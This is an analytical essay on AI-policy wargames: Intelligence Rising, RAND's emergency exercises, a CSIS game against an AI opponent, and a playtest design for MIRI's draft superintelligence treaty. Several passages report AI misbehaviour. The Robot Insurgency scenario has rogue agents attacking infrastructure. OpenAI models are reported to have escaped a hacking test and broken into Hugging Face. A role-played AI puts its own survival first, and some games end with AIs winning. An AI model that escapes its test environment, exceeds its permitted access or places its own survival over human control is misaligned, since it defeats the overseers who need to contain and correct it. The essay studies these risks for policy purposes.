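Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran 43 games, lasting almost 200 hours in total, between September 2020 and July 2024. To collect what they had learned, they brought in Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not run any of the games. Saeri gave each of them the notes from their own games. They then separately answered three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, what kept recurring in play, and how running the games had changed their own views. They put the answers on virtual sticky notes and together sorted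 them into groups.

This produced twelve recurring patterns. Theft was among the most common events, with teams copying a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) or stealing its research secrets. The companies generally raced each other, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. Blocs usually formed along national lines, and when one bloc was about to lose, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

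Teams made agreements, but usually only after a government had intervened, by nationalising a company in China or forming a public-private partnership in the United States. Even then, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Conflicts over Taiwan sometimes disrupted the chip supply, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

It is hard to put a number on "often". The facilitators had a form for recording the main events after each game, but they completed it for only 17 of the 43 games. For the other 26, they relied on memory and any reports they had written for clients, and a war is easier to remember than a quiet game in which a treaty held. They had also been exchanging lessons for years, so the similarity of their three lists is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. An observer with a checklist could have kept a more reliable count.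 If force had been used in 60 percent of 43 comparable games, for example, the organisers could have estimated the underlying rate at roughly 45 to 75 percent.

The choice of players also affects how the games unfold. In at least 25 of the games, most players worked in AI development or AI governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. Such players know what a company might plausibly do, but they also bring expectations about how an AI race would go.

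Of the 35 games with a physical location, 21 were in the United Kingdom and none were in China. That makes it difficult to accept one of the twelve patterns, that China is generally more consistent and rational than the United States in reducing risk. It may be true, but these games mainly show how people in Britain and a few other countries imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators noticed a similar problem when even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

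### How much of the race is in the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about the largest weakness, which is that the same people designed the game, ran it and reported on it. They acknowledge that they pushed the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. Facilitators also differed over how to resolve the nationalisation of a company and how to decide whether an advanced AI system was safe, and the safety ruling can determine whether everybody loses.

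The technology tree also has choices built into it: research leads to radically transformative AI, and every team advances towards it along the same two lanes. The finding that several teams often arrive together depends heavily on the rules for advancing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each need four advances and can make at most one per turn. If each attempt has a five-in-six chance of success, they finish on the same turn in 36 percent of games. If each attempt has an even chance, the figure is 11 percent. Turn length also matters, because two companies that finish eight months apart can tie if a turn lasts a year.

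Governments' slowness in the game also comes partly from the rules. The facilitators concluded that policy tends to be slow and reactive, but the game gives a government only two policy actions per turn, however many companies, spies and side effects it has to deal with. The designers set this limit to represent real governments' limited attention, but the exact number was their choice, and a government with four actions might have seemed much more responsive.

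The attacks by the losing bloc are harder to judge. Teams don't have to use force, so the games do show that people who know a good deal about AI can persuade themselves to go to war over it. But most of the attacks come near the end, so, as with the last-round nuclear strikes in SIGNAL, the losers may have attacked only because they had nothing left to lose in the game. Playing two more turns after radically transformative AI appears would help show whether they attacked for that reason or because they feared the winner.

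The companies' double talk about safety is the result that most clearly came from the players' own choices. The rules allowed secrecy and the victory conditions gave players a reason to hurry, but each company could have kept its word. The players chose not to, apparently in many different groups.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a chart of policies that researchers have proposed for governing advanced AI, and they left the games that used it out of the study. They could now compare those games with the ones they studied. If agreements last longer in the games with the policy tree, the earlier agreements were fragile partly because players had to invent a way to police them during a busy afternoon.

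### RAND's two-turn emergencies

RAND's exercises about AI cover about a week, while Intelligence Rising covers years. They use a format called "The Day After", which RAND developed for studies of nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes one such exercise, about attacks on computer networks during a conflict with Iran, which RAND staff ran six times in the first half of 1995 and revised as they went.

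In the AI version, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group on the emergency, which is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players discuss courses of action that their staffs have supposedly prepared. They then agree on advice for the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. At the end they look back at their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

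The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so busy officials can attend. Girven, of RAND, reported in autumn 2025 that the organisation had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times in a year, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is about 13 people per run. RAND's later *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

The game is fast because RAND writes both turns in advance, but this means the players' advice has no effect. A group that orders a perfect response gets the same bad news in turn two as a group that blunders. Without adjudication, the format is close to a seminar discussion, although the roles and the deadline make it livelier. It can show what people want to know and what they would recommend, but not whether their recommendations would work.

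These are some of the exercises that RAND has reported on:

| Scenario | Runs | Players | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 60 to 96, at the usual group size | China announces a crash programme, then an American company says it has got there first |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | A deadly cyberattack turns out to be the work of AI agents that nobody controls |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | A virus designed with AI escapes and causes a pandemic |
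| European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 each | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks |

Another scenario in the series is called Cyber Surprise.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, describes a game about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In turn one, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In turn two, a leading American company says it has crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI and asks the government for direct support.

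The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to have people who could check such claims quickly. They also discussed ways to speed up American companies, such as investing in them, relaxing energy regulations or giving them access to confidential government data.

After that, the players' advice depended on what they thought AGI would do. Players who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, taken too quickly for the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who worried more about the dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

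This is a useful account of where the players disagreed, but they seem to have held most of those views before they arrived. If so, a session's recommendation depends on who was invited, since people who fear Chinese dominance will choose to race and safety researchers will attempt détente. RAND could measure this by asking players to write down their views on the first-mover advantage before the briefing and again after the discussion. Any change would be evidence of what the discussion had added.

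The other gap is that nobody plays China. Some of the options could make the nuclear balance between the United States and China less stable, depending on how Beijing reacted. Two Moonshots can't show that reaction, whereas the Chinese team in Intelligence Rising can at least retaliate. RAND has a separate game, Breakwater, which seems to concern the risk of instability between the two countries, judging by the title of a 2026 report on RAND's *Abby Doll* publications page. The Day After exercises instead concern one government's advice in an emergency.

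### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. In turn one, someone has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate.

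The players soon noticed that the best responses to the different suspects were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to deter a further move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players would want a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise its forces against China while asking for its help.

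The players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of power stations and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines across the country, since it would first have to know which machines existed and then get their makers to cooperate, including makers abroad. Some suggested building physical off-switches into the machines. Two of the groups discussed how to introduce these switches and also raised concerns about security and civil rights.

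The call for better attribution is a less informative finding, because the scenario withheld the attacker's identity and then made the players' decisions depend on it. The conflict between deterring China and needing its help is more interesting. RAND could test how much it matters by letting turn one affect turn two. A group that had sent the fleet towards Taiwan would then have to ask Beijing for help, and a player representing China could decide whether to give it.

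Only the fourth run resembled a real meeting of the committee, because all eleven of its players were current or former government officials. The other three runs had six such officials among 39 players, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Pauly's comparison of officials with students suggests that the mix of players could affect how drastic the recommendations were, so the fourth run would be worth reporting separately.

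The scenario seems less like science fiction now than it did in 2025. *Red Kraken*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were being tested on their hacking skills, and they found a way onto the internet and broke in to complete the test. OpenAI explained what its models had done and why, whereas RAND's players had no developer to ask and asked for experts who could work out a rogue AI's motives.

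### Viral Uplift and the European cabinets

Viral Uplift has been run ten times, more than any other of these scenarios. In the scenario, someone designs a virus with the help of AI and releases it by accident. As the virus spreads around the world, governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026).

The players disagreed about whether AI merely helps people who could already make a biological weapon or also enables others to make one. If it mainly helps existing experts, it makes sense for a government to watch them, but if it turns amateurs into experts, restricting the AI models looks more attractive. Players also worried that tight restrictions would hold back science and commerce. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and earlier warning of outbreaks.

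A scenario that opens with a pandemic draws attention to surveillance, but players could still have put limits on AI models first, and across ten groups they didn't. The ranking would be more convincing if RAND also ran a version in which intelligence officers discover the design before anyone has made the virus. If surveillance still came first, the pandemic opening would be unlikely to explain it.

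RAND Europe worked on the European exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played members of their cabinets. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting its own mistake.

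This is a better conflict of interest than any in the American scenarios. A minister who wants to stop the attacks has to act against a national champion and explain to voters why it received public money. The two host ministries in the clarification game create a similar problem, in which the awkward decision lies inside one government.

In turn two, a competitor releases an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, so anyone can download and run it. Whatever influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer no longer helps, because the criminals can switch models. The organisers evidently wanted officials to feel this loss, and the exercise is a good way to teach the point. It can't show how likely such a release is, or how much of the harm a government could prevent by acting quickly in turn one.

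The officials spent much of their two hours debating whether they were facing a national crisis or a routine problem, and they concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. This is probably the most credible finding in the RAND series, because it describes what the players did, and the scenario left them free to declare a crisis at the start. They were also senior officials of the kind who would have to make that decision in real life.

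Their other main complaint was that they could not assess the model independently and had to trust the developer's account. The scenario gave them no alternative, so they were almost bound to reach this conclusion.

### Lawmakers against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a tabletop exercise for members of the US House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. A bipartisan group played the American government. An AI agent called Red Kraken, which CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played the Chinese government.

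The game was set in the summer of 2027. The Chinese military had nearly sealed off Taiwan and was preparing cyberattacks to delay American forces on their way to the region. Each side had a limited number of tokens to place on ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight railways, and five involved AI or information, such as logistics software and sensor data. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than the other.

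The lawmakers placed their defences first and spread them widely. Red Kraken then concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In the second move it attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the computer services that connect shippers with their customers. In the third it targeted the data planners use to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

CSIS concluded that every defensive choice revealed priorities, which let the attacker move to whatever was poorly protected. The token rule nearly guarantees this result. If the attacker has ten tokens and can see where the defender's are, the defender needs eight tokens on each of the ten targets, 80 in all, to be safe everywhere. With fewer, the attacker can put all ten on the weakest target and win it. The account suggests that Red Kraken moved second and could respond to what it saw.

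Real defenders have this problem too, so the rule is reasonable. Lawmakers who have lost a port after spreading their tokens across ten targets may well remember the problem better than if they had read about it in a briefing. But the game was almost certain to end this way, so we can learn little from it about how vulnerable American ports are. The lawmakers' choices about what to leave exposed are more informative. In the second move, they protected the big transport hubs but neglected the commercial services that the hubs depend on. If other groups of lawmakers played the same move and most of them neglected the same services, CSIS would have found a real blind spot.

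### Findings from play and findings from the scenario

A rough way to separate the two is to ask whether the players could have produced the opposite result.

| Finding | Exercise | Could it have gone the other way? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies promise more safety than they deliver | Intelligence Rising | Yes, they could have kept their promises |
| Governments react slowly | Intelligence Rising | With difficulty, given two policy actions per turn |
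| The right response depends on who attacked | Robot Insurgency | Hardly, because the scenario hides the attacker |
| Disease surveillance is the top priority | Viral Uplift | Yes, though a pandemic has already begun |
| Officials argue over what counts as a crisis | European exercises | Yes, they could have declared one at once |
| Governments depend on what developers tell them | European exercises | No, the scenario offers no other source |
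| Attackers find the undefended targets | CSIS | Hardly, if the attacker sees the defences and moves second |

A finding marked "no" in the last column may still be true. Governments' dependence on developers comes up in almost every game. Players wanted independent technical knowledge in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the European exercises, and Intelligence Rising's facilitators concluded that states are always catching up with the last generation of AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because three of the four cases come from one organisation using one format. A researcher could also establish this dependence without a game, by asking each government how many of its staff can test an advanced AI model and how long a test takes.

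The organisers' results differ most on the use of force. Intelligence Rising often ends with the losing side attacking, while players in Two Moonshots disagreed about whether to confront China or come to terms with it. This difference isn't evidence that officials are more peaceful than the people who play Intelligence Rising, because the formats differ too. Players in a Day After exercise such as Two Moonshots advise a president who never acts, and they stop after a week of game time, long before anyone has won or lost. Comparing the two groups of players would require giving them the same crisis and the same number of turns.

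### Effects on policy

Hardly any public evidence connects these games to a change in policy. The organisers mostly report what players thought governments should do. Girven describes the purpose of the RAND series as preparedness, so the reports list plans and capabilities that a government might want. The reports don't show whether any government has since written such a plan, and plans for responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI would probably be secret.

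The exercises reach people with influence. RAND's American players included serving officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The players in the CSIS game can vote on laws, and CSIS used its account of the game to recommend several, including more money for state and local cyber defence. At least one of the bills it backed was before Congress in June, a month before the game. CSIS also wants Congress to fund more games with AI opponents and to work with organisations like CSIS on them, so it has an interest in the method's reputation.

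Intelligence Rising has had paying clients, and four of its 43 games were for AI companies. Axios also covered it in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), which repeated the warning that governments sometimes resort to military action when they feel they are falling behind. Neither the clients nor the coverage is evidence that a company or ministry did anything differently as a result.

The best-documented change of mind is that of the facilitators, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who write that running the games made them much more worried about a race, and especially about a direct military conflict over AI. They also became more willing to accept that China might win, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They may have learned something real from watching so many groups fail to cooperate. But Levine warned in 1964 that people who have played through a future start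 to find it probable, and these three facilitators had each played through the same one at least fifteen times.

The influence of the European exercises is easy to test because their recommendations are specific. A year after the sessions, someone could ask the German, Dutch and French governments whether they have agreed on a threshold for declaring an AI emergency, and whether the officials who wrote it had attended.

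## Playing through a draft AI treaty

Players in the race games and emergency exercises had no treaty text, so they had to invent any agreement during play. A stricter test is to give players a written treaty and see which clauses cause trouble. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, published a text detailed enough for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such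 a treaty, but want a text ready if that changes.

### What the draft requires

The draft works mainly by controlling chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, and requires states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The draft measures training runs by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

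| Subject | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Registration (Article V) | Within 120 days, each state moves its larger clusters into declared facilities and registers the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days. |
| Training (Article IV) | No new training run may exceed 10^24 operations, and no further training of an existing model may exceed 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. |
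| Research (Articles VIII and IX) | A technical body decides which research on stronger general-purpose AI, cheaper training or better AI chips to ban and which to supervise. Inspectors may interview researchers. |
| Inspection (Articles VII and X) | Monitors watch declared facilities continuously. If the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection of a suspected site, the host must give access within 24 hours. |
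| Disputes (Article XI) | A state acknowledges another's question within 36 hours and answers within five days. |
| Enforcement (Article XII) | States use sanctions first and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence. |
| Withdrawal (Article XV) | A state gives twelve months' notice and, in that time, gives up its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. |

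The training limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations as the limit allows to train its V3 model. But researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and the computing needed to reach a given ability has been falling by about two thirds each year. A fixed limit would therefore allow stronger models every year, so Scher and colleagues also restrict research, though they say this is normally a bad idea. A treaty for use now would also need strict rules on running existing models, since a model that can do AI research is dangerous without further training. Scher and colleagues expected such rules to be much harder to check.

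Two bodies run the treaty. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, decides by consensus. The technical body keeps the registers and coordinates the monitoring, but either Council member can veto its decisions.

### What a close reading finds

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspection on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspections under the Convention go ahead unless a large majority objects, but theirs need the approval of both Council members, so either member can block an inspection on its own territory. The same rule seems to let an accused member block a finding that it broke the treaty.

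The United States or China can veto a visit by inspectors, but neither can veto enforcement. Any member state with credible evidence may act against a suspected facility, including by air strike, without asking the Council first.

Copying the convention's rule, which bars both accuser and accused from voting, wouldn't solve this, because a dispute between the two members would leave nobody to vote. If only the accused lost its vote, the accuser would decide alone. The draft does reduce the damage in other ways. Each power runs its own intelligence effort, neither may interfere with the other's satellites, and employees who report violations can get asylum.

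The text also sets no deadline for the Council's vote on an inspection, and it has no rule on whether a Council member that has given notice of withdrawal keeps its veto for the next twelve months. Desk analysis has found at least one other fault. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports a gap in the threshold for registering clusters, and the institute has since tightened that threshold.

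### A four-turn game

The game below is an illustration. Nobody has played it, and only the treaty's limits and deadlines come from the draft.

Two invented countries, the host and the requesting government, hold the Council's two seats. After a flood at a data centre in the host country, 2,000 chips, each equal to an H100, have disappeared from the register, where the only explanation recorded is an "emergency transfer". The draft lets a state move chips in an emergency and report the move as soon as practicable. The company that owns the chips now has them in a research laboratory it also owns. Before play, the control team draws a card. In the innocent version, the chips are switched off and waiting for repairs. In the guilty version, the company is using them for a training run above the limit, and the host's security minister knows.

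Seven people play. The requesting government has a foreign minister and an intelligence chief, who wants to protect secret sources. The host has a foreign minister, who doesn't know which card came up, and a security minister, who does. The other three play the company, the head of the technical body, and a smaller member state that has no seat on the Council. The control team plays the inspectors, parliaments and newspapers.

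In turn one, the requesting government reads the register. It can then ask the host a question or immediately ask the Council for an inspection. Asking a question is friendlier but takes time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the training limit, so 2,000 would need just under six days. Waiting five days for an answer and one for access would take six days, so the 2,000 chips could reach the limit before inspectors get in, even if the Council votes instantly.

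In turn two, the technical body asks to see the chips, because the draft requires it to verify emergency transfers. The company will probably object because, according to its brief, it keeps unreleased designs in the laboratory that are worth more than the chips. The host can refuse the visit on grounds of trade secrets or offer more limited access, such as letting inspectors seal the chips and cut their power supply. If the host opens the laboratory, the later turns are about what the inspectors found there.

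In turn three, the control team gives the requesting government a satellite image showing that the laboratory is unusually warm, and a statement from an anonymous employee. In the innocent version, the heat comes from machines drying the chips. The requesting government can ask for a challenge inspection, but it must decide how much of its evidence to reveal. If the host votes no, the Council splits one to one and the request fails.

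In turn four, the host's parliament demands that it leave the treaty unless the accusations stop. The host can give notice of withdrawal, bluff or offer a late visit. The requesting government can wait, impose sanctions, leave the treaty or attack the laboratory.

| Turn | Clauses under strain | What the control team records | Result that would justify redrafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ambiguous declaration | Emergency transfers, five-day answers | When the answer arrives and what it leaves out | Players can't tell an innocent host's answer from a guilty one's |
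| 2. Refused visit | Checks on transfers, protection of secrets | Every offer of access, and the secret behind every refusal | Innocent hosts refuse in at least half of their games |
| 3. Split vote | Consensus in the Council | The votes, and each player's private estimate of the chance that the host is guilty | Innocent hosts veto nearly as often as guilty ones |
| 4. Threat to withdraw | Twelve months' notice, enforcement | Each government's actions, and the milder ones it considered | In three of ten innocent games, a government attacks or leaves |

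A guilty host's veto is predictable without a game, but innocent hosts are harder to predict, and how often they veto an inspection determines how much a veto reveals. Suppose the requesting government starts with a 20 percent suspicion, and guilty hosts veto nine times out of ten. If innocent hosts veto six times out of ten, a veto should raise the suspicion only to 27 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.66). If innocent hosts veto one time in ten, it should rise to 69 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.26). Players' private estimates show whether they reason this way. If the host's chips are switched off, but a government whose suspicion should be 27 percent writes down 80 percent and orders an attack over them, the consensus rule has helped to start a war.

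Ten games of each version would be a reasonable start. Suppose a good treaty should end in an attack or a departure in no more than one innocent game out of twenty. The chance of three or more such endings in ten innocent games would then be at most about 1 percent. The organisers could next run another twenty games with a different clause, such as one that lets each Council member order five inspections a year without a vote. With new players in every game, each set of twenty would take 140 people.

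### What people have played so far

Nobody appears to have published a game played under the MIRI draft. The best-described games about stopping an AI race come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. About a dozen people play roles such as the American president, and one player represents everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covers a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. A dice roll gave it values that weren't evil but put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans.

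Another player has described two games in which a government tried to stop the race. In the first, the American government was far more worried and competent than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international pause, which held, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. Without a deal, the United States would probably win the race, so China was happy to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned. It couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. One organiser thought China could have played more aggressively, but the scenario began only about nine months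 before superintelligence.

That explanation is plausible, but two games can't establish it. If the leading country made no difference and humans won half of all games, this pair of results would occur a quarter of the time. The AI's values are also drawn at random, and they may have mattered more than who proposed the pause. The organisers could test the explanation by fixing those values and playing each version several times. The first game also assumed an American government that wanted a pause, so it is evidence that a pause can hold, but not that the United States would seek one. Agreements in Intelligence Rising were more fragile. Another participant in an AI Futures game wished the game master, who had time only for quick rulings, could respond more accurately to creative strategies.

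Few official or semi-official bodies have published anything closer to a treaty test in 2026. UNICC (2026), the United Nations' computing centre, simulated a cyber crisis in Geneva on 6 May. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) includes data from a tabletop exercise on the assurances governments want when they buy military AI. In Shamir and colleagues' exercises, officials dealt with a crime wave and had no treaty partner.

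Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese have used role-play at least once. An official told DefenseScoop (2024) about a scenario involving two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which an algorithm's mistake causes one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. The organisers wanted to show that broad principles wouldn't help either military in a real incident. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a similar dialogue for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants explain that such talks can explore ideas that governments can disown, but they report no games. The American University students' unfinished negotiation is therefore the nearest published test of an AI treaty text, though governments may have run others in secret.

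### More assurance, fewer secrets

Countries may refuse inspections that would expose their secrets, as happened in turn two, and this problem may be worse for AI than for most earlier technologies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. To see whether a run stayed under the limit, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are doing. The same information reveals how quickly a country could mobilise its computers and how a leading company organises its most valuable work.

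A host government that worries about revealing secrets through its data will restrict that data. The other government is then less certain that the host is complying, and the deal's opponents at home use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host worry more. Better analysis software doesn't solve this problem, because software that can spot a hidden training run can also extract more secrets from harmless-looking records.

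A similar conflict helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Suppose each inspection had a 20 percent chance of exposing a secret test. Three inspections would have a 49 percent chance of exposing it, and seven would have a 79 percent chance. Scientists can estimate the chance for a single inspection, but governments have to decide whether 49 percent is enough, weighing the remaining doubt against the number of foreign inspectors they will tolerate.

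Engineers have an answer to part of this problem. Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed check on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. A working paper of June 2026, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes equipment for existing data centres that would disclose only what both sides agreed on in advance. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that, with serious effort, states could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years.

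Daley replies that such methods can limit what a device reveals, but can't stop a rival from combining its readings with satellite images and hiring records. They also can't determine how much doubt is acceptable. A game could examine that last point by giving half of the groups, in turn two, a device that shows only whether the chips have exceeded the limit. If the requesting governments in those groups still insist on walking through the laboratory, better engineering won't be enough. Daley wants engineers, companies and government agencies to test what monitoring systems detect and what they leak, perhaps at first in unofficial exercises, before governments settle into fixed positions.

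### Who inspects, and what sets off an inspection

Past treaties offer some guidance on who should carry out inspections. In April 2026, about 60 researchers and students spent two days analysing arms control data from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. The data covered 99 arrangements for checking compliance in treaties from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that states inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements between two parties. But international institutions handled nine of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections.

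The MIRI draft has features of both groups. Two states control it, but it depends on challenge inspections, which negotiators have usually assigned to an institution. The draft gives them to a team of inspectors that both the accuser and the accused have approved. The data can't show whether this would work, because they record what negotiators chose rather than how well it turned out, and there are only 13 cases.

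In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new international inspectorate and a way to avoid the veto. Unusual readings from chip and power monitoring would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The need to make such an accusation is the main reason nobody has used the chemical weapons clause.

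False alarms could outnumber the inspections the treaty allows. Suppose a country has 1,000 declared sites, and each week's check of a site has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. That would produce an average of 52 false alarms a year, while the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Somebody would have to choose which alarms to follow up, which would make the process political again. Staffing could also be a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

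### A deal made in two weeks

Some people who follow AI verification doubt that governments will start with a long treaty. They expect something like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days to act. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. They think an alarmed president would want a rough interim deal with China to gain time, and would check it with existing tools such as satellites, spies, inspectors and export records. They conclude that researchers should prepare simple measures now and leave elaborate hardware until governments are ready to pay for it.

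This is probably right about the first deal. The nine months in the AI Futures game were shorter than the MIRI draft's notice period for withdrawal. But leaders in a hurry may copy clauses from any available text, so a fault in a published draft could end up in an emergency agreement. MIRI doesn't expect governments to start with its full treaty either. It suggests that they begin with joint declarations and limited exchanges of information, and negotiate limits later.

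Others would stop well short of limits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours regular technical exchanges that could lead to shared understandings without formal commitments. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want standing talks about AI incidents, drawing on the two countries' experience with talks on military safety at sea. Even talks can be hard to arrange. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced a new official AI dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement.

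Organisers could test a hasty deal by giving two teams two hours to write a one-page agreement, then having them play the four turns of the worked game under its terms. If most teams forget to say who decides whether an inspection goes ahead, the drafters will know to prepare a sentence on that in advance.

### The case against AI arms control

Critics such as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose a treaty of any length. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, they argue that China would cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. They also argue that slowing everyone down would help China catch up, because it is behind in chips and leading models. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector couldn't tell the two uses apart. They would rather use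 American and allied control of chips and chip-making machines to hold China back.

The point about the legal brief is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one to a treaty on chips and large training runs, which are close to what Dodge and Hochberg themselves want to control. Their evidence that export controls leak is a problem for both plans. For example, Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. If nobody knew where such chips had gone, a treaty register would start with gaps, but the treaty would at least oblige China to help find them.

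The warning about cheating is more serious, and the Council's consensus rule adds to the problem because a cheating country with a seat can keep inspectors out. A game can show whether a player who decides to cheat gets caught, but not whether the Chinese government would cheat, since the players can only guess at its intentions. Under this draft, catching a cheat would depend heavily on spies and informants.

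The country in the lead may also see no reason to sign. Daley concedes that if a large enough lead in AI would be lasting and decisive, the leader would have no incentive to accept even monitoring. The game with the Chinese-led pause had a similar result. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty, but they reply that nobody wins a race to superintelligence if whoever builds it loses control of it. A government's decision to sign may therefore depend more on how dangerous it believes the technology is than on the treaty's clauses. The organisers could test this by giving half of the leading country's teams a briefing that puts the risk of human extinction at 10 percent, the figure that Scher and colleagues use, and the other half one that puts it at 0.1 percent. If the first half sign and the second half refuse every version of the text, better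 evidence about the risk would help the treaty more than redrafting it.

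## Language models as players and umpires

Each set of twenty games under the MIRI draft would need 140 new players, more than most organisers can find. Language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could fill all seven seats and start again as soon as a game ends. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that models can play hundreds of games in hours, whereas dozens of human games take months. A small research group could then compare two versions of a clause with sample sizes that few studies with human players have reached. But the results would help treaty drafters only if governments would decide roughly as the models do.

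### Setting up a model

In the clarification game, a model playing the company would need a prompt, the text that sets out its role, goals and information. The organisers could use the human player's private brief almost unchanged. Their software would also have to include a log or summary of earlier turns in each new request, because a model normally keeps no record of them.

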